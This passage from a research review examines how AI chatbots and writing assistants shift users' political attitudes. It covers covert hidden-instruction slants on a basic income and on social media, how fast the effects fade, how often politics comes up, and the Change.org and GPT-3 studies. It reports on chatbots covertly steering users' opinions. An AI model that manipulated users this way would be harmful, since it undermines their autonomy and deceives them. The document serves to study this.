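People the chatbot steered towards a basic income moved by 0.057 SD, while those it steered against the policy moved by 0.022 SD. The first draft of the instruction had produced favourable mentions four times as often as critical ones. The researchers adjusted it to balance the two in testing, but the imbalance returned in live use, and the critical passages often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. An operator who instructs a model to lean one way may therefore get a weaker slant than they asked for.

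Timing also inflates the gap. The researchers surveyed people minutes after the open conversation, but a covert argument might have appeared weeks before the final survey. Some participants had talked about a relevant subject, such as the economy, shortly before they took it:

| Last relevant conversation | Average shift in the group | Estimated shift among people who received an argument |
|---|---|---|
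| Within 24 hours of the survey | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Within seven days | 0.059 SD | 0.087 SD |
| Everyone, regardless of timing | 0.034 SD | 0.068 SD |

Among exposed people who had just discussed the economy, the estimated shift was about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and these people may differ from others in how easily they change their minds. But we would expect this pattern if a brief argument had a modest effect that soon faded. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first had found so little, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have remained by then.

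More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would have to raise the topic. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the estimated effect did not rise with predicted chances. This result doesn't rule out a larger effect with more exposure. The whole effect is only 0.034 SD, and the margin of error allows an increase of about that size for people one standard deviation above average in predicted chances.

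Users in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to find it biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed users harder would lose customers, which is plausible but goes beyond what they observed.

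The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be on a commercial chatbot, since the researchers paid people for regular use, chose a policy on which people's views are easy to change, and added features that created more chances to raise the policy. On the other hand, participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and the researchers gave the models a restrained instruction and did not train them to persuade. A determined company could instruct its models more forcefully and train them to persuade.

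### How long a shift lasts

The researchers also ran a side experiment that more closely resembles the writing studies. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, got a version with a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health. The other half got a version that gave both sides roughly equal weight, a comparison the first co-writing experiment lacked.

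The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, slightly less than the shifts of about 0.2 SD that Jakesch and colleagues measured in 2023. Velez and colleagues then removed both instructions and repeated the questions in later surveys.

| Time since the first survey | Shift towards the favourable view |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 SD |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 SD |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 SD (not significant) |

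About 60% of the shift remained after three weeks, so people weren't just repeating what they had just read. By nine weeks, nearly all of it had disappeared. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD, so the exact course of the decline is uncertain. The researchers did not preregister this analysis.

The result depends on more than whether users were discussing the topic. Velez and colleagues treat the two hidden instructions as similar, but the one for social media was much more forceful. The model had to make the favourable case throughout, volunteer no harms and steer web searches towards supporting evidence, while the instruction for a basic income allowed a sentence or two in favour. The side experiment shows that hidden instructions can shift attitudes when the user is discussing the subject and the model argues forcefully for one side.

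Other studies also find effects that partly last for a few weeks. In experiments where people talked with chatbots about election candidates, about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

Fading determines whether small shifts can add up, a question that the single-session experiments left open. The social media figures roughly fit a shift that halves every four weeks, which would leave 0.035 SD of the original 0.168 after nine. Suppose that each writing session adds the same shift and that what is left of earlier shifts carries over. The total just after a session then approaches:

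long-run shift = shift per session / (1 − share left by the next session)

| Sessions on the topic | Share left by the next session | Long-run shift, as a multiple of one session's |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 84% | 6.3 |
| Every four weeks | 50% | 2.0 |
| Twice a year | 1% | 1.0 |

The first row is certainly too high. It assumes that every session shifts the writer by 0.2 SD, which would leave someone who writes weekly 1.3 SD from where they started, more than three times the effect of the open conversation. Later sessions presumably add less, because the writer has already seen the arguments. The last row is more informative because it doesn't depend much on that assumption. When someone writes about a subject twice a year, each shift has practically disappeared before the next one, so the assistant's influence never builds up.

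### How often politics comes up

Most people rarely discuss any particular political issue with AI. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. At ten conversations a week, an average user would discuss abortion about once every five years. Economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations, which is partly why the researchers chose a basic income as their issue.

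Commercial data suggest the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in late September, 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, when influence would matter most, the shares rose to about 10% for politics and more than 5% for elections or voting. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, which many voters know little about beforehand.

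A small share of a huge number of conversations can still reach many people, as Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* argues by comparison with Facebook. Facebook's executives used to point out that only about 6% of what users saw was political. That didn't settle the dispute about the company's influence on elections, because the site had billions of users. But a large audience doesn't make each person's shift larger. The 0.034 SD in the field experiment is already an average over everyone who had the slanted chatbot, including those the slant never reached.

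### Politer words in arguments about guns

A suggestion can change what someone writes about politics without changing their position. An early example is *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,574 people discussed gun laws by text chat in October 2022, each with a partner who disagreed. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person received help from GPT-3. At every other turn, the program held back that person's message and offered three new versions: one that restated the partner's point, one that acknowledged the partner's right to their view, and one that was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit one first, or keep the original.

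Writers accepted a rephrasing about two-thirds of the time. The new messages contained more agreement, acknowledgement and positive emotion than the ones they replaced, but covered the same topics. In chats with at least one suggestion, the assisted writers' partners rated the conversation's quality 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect people on the other side of the debate.

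Views on gun laws moved slightly in all the chats. The researchers found no evidence that the assistant added to this shift in either the writer or the partner. They had predicted this because they designed the suggestions to keep the writer's position and arguments. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which slanted completions shifted attitudes. A politer version of "I want fewer gun laws" contains no new argument against that view and doesn't direct the writer's attention to one.

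One attitude that did change was the assisted writers' willingness to respect their opponents, which rose about as much as their partners' did. They may have inferred respect from their own politer messages, as self-perception theory would predict, or responded to a partner who had become friendlier. Nearly three months later, Argyle and colleagues found no sign of the effects.

### A writing assistant in daily use

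No comparable field experiment has measured the attitudes of people who write with an ordinary assistant for weeks. The closest field evidence concerns the petition site Change.org, which added a tool in 2023 that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got it eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used that delay to estimate its effect:

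effect = change in the three countries − change in Australia over the same period

The estimate is sound if petitions in all four countries would have changed in the same way without the tool, as they had before the launch. Access to the tool made the median petition 49% longer and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. Raters found petitions written with access to the tool 0.86 SD more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within a month did not rise. The estimated change was a fall of 2.5 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 1.3 points.

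Again, a large effect on paid readers was not seen in ordinary use. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may do less to promote a petition they didn't write themselves, that readers may suspect AI, or that the drafts may lack the local detail that wins support. They didn't measure what petition writers believed, so the study can't show whether the tool changed their minds.

The field experiment on chatbots may understate how much writing assistants influence users. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to change the subject, and even when it had one, it mentioned a basic income only about 11% of the time. An inline completion appears when the user is already writing on the topic, and it can appear at every pause. It also doesn't look out of place, whereas two sentences on a basic income may in a conversation about a mortgage. The user then builds the argument into their own text,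 and in Williams-Ceci's 2026 experiment on standardized testing, completions shifted attitudes more than a list of the same model's arguments did. If this is right, the social media side experiment is the better guide. Its shift of 0.17 SD was still detectable three weeks later.

The user's choice to avoid AI may also matter less over time. By early 2026, Change.org's home page no longer gave some visitors a way to start a petition without the AI tool. Much of what people write every week also has nothing to do with elections. A doctor answers similar questions from patients every day, and a manager keeps writing about the same staff. If an assistant's suggestions are slanted on those subjects, users will see them often, and any shift will have little time to fade between messages.

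On the other reading, writing assistants reach even fewer people on political questions than chatbots do. Reading about politics takes less effort than writing about it. According to Free Systems, nearly half of political requests to Claude in April and May led to an explanation and more than a fifth to an analysis or summary, while few produced a document. Even among people who had started a petition on Change.org, only 6.38% wrote more than one in three years. People who write about politics are also likely to care about it, and Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

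The effect on a whole population can be estimated by multiplying three numbers:

average shift = share of people who write on the topic × shift per writer × share of the shift that remains

If 5% of people write about a policy with a slanted assistant over two months, each shifts by 0.2 SD and 60% of that shift remains, the average shift across the population is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.006 SD. That is less than a fifth of the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD. Even if none of the shift faded, 17% of the population would have to write about the policy to match that effect. Ordinary assistants are also less slanted than the ones in the experiments, which would reduce the shift per writer.

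The case for limited influence is therefore stronger for national politics, which few people write about with AI suggestions, than for subjects people write about at work. For work subjects, the shift per writer is unknown, because the co-writing experiments tested opinions on public controversies, not on patients, colleagues or customers.
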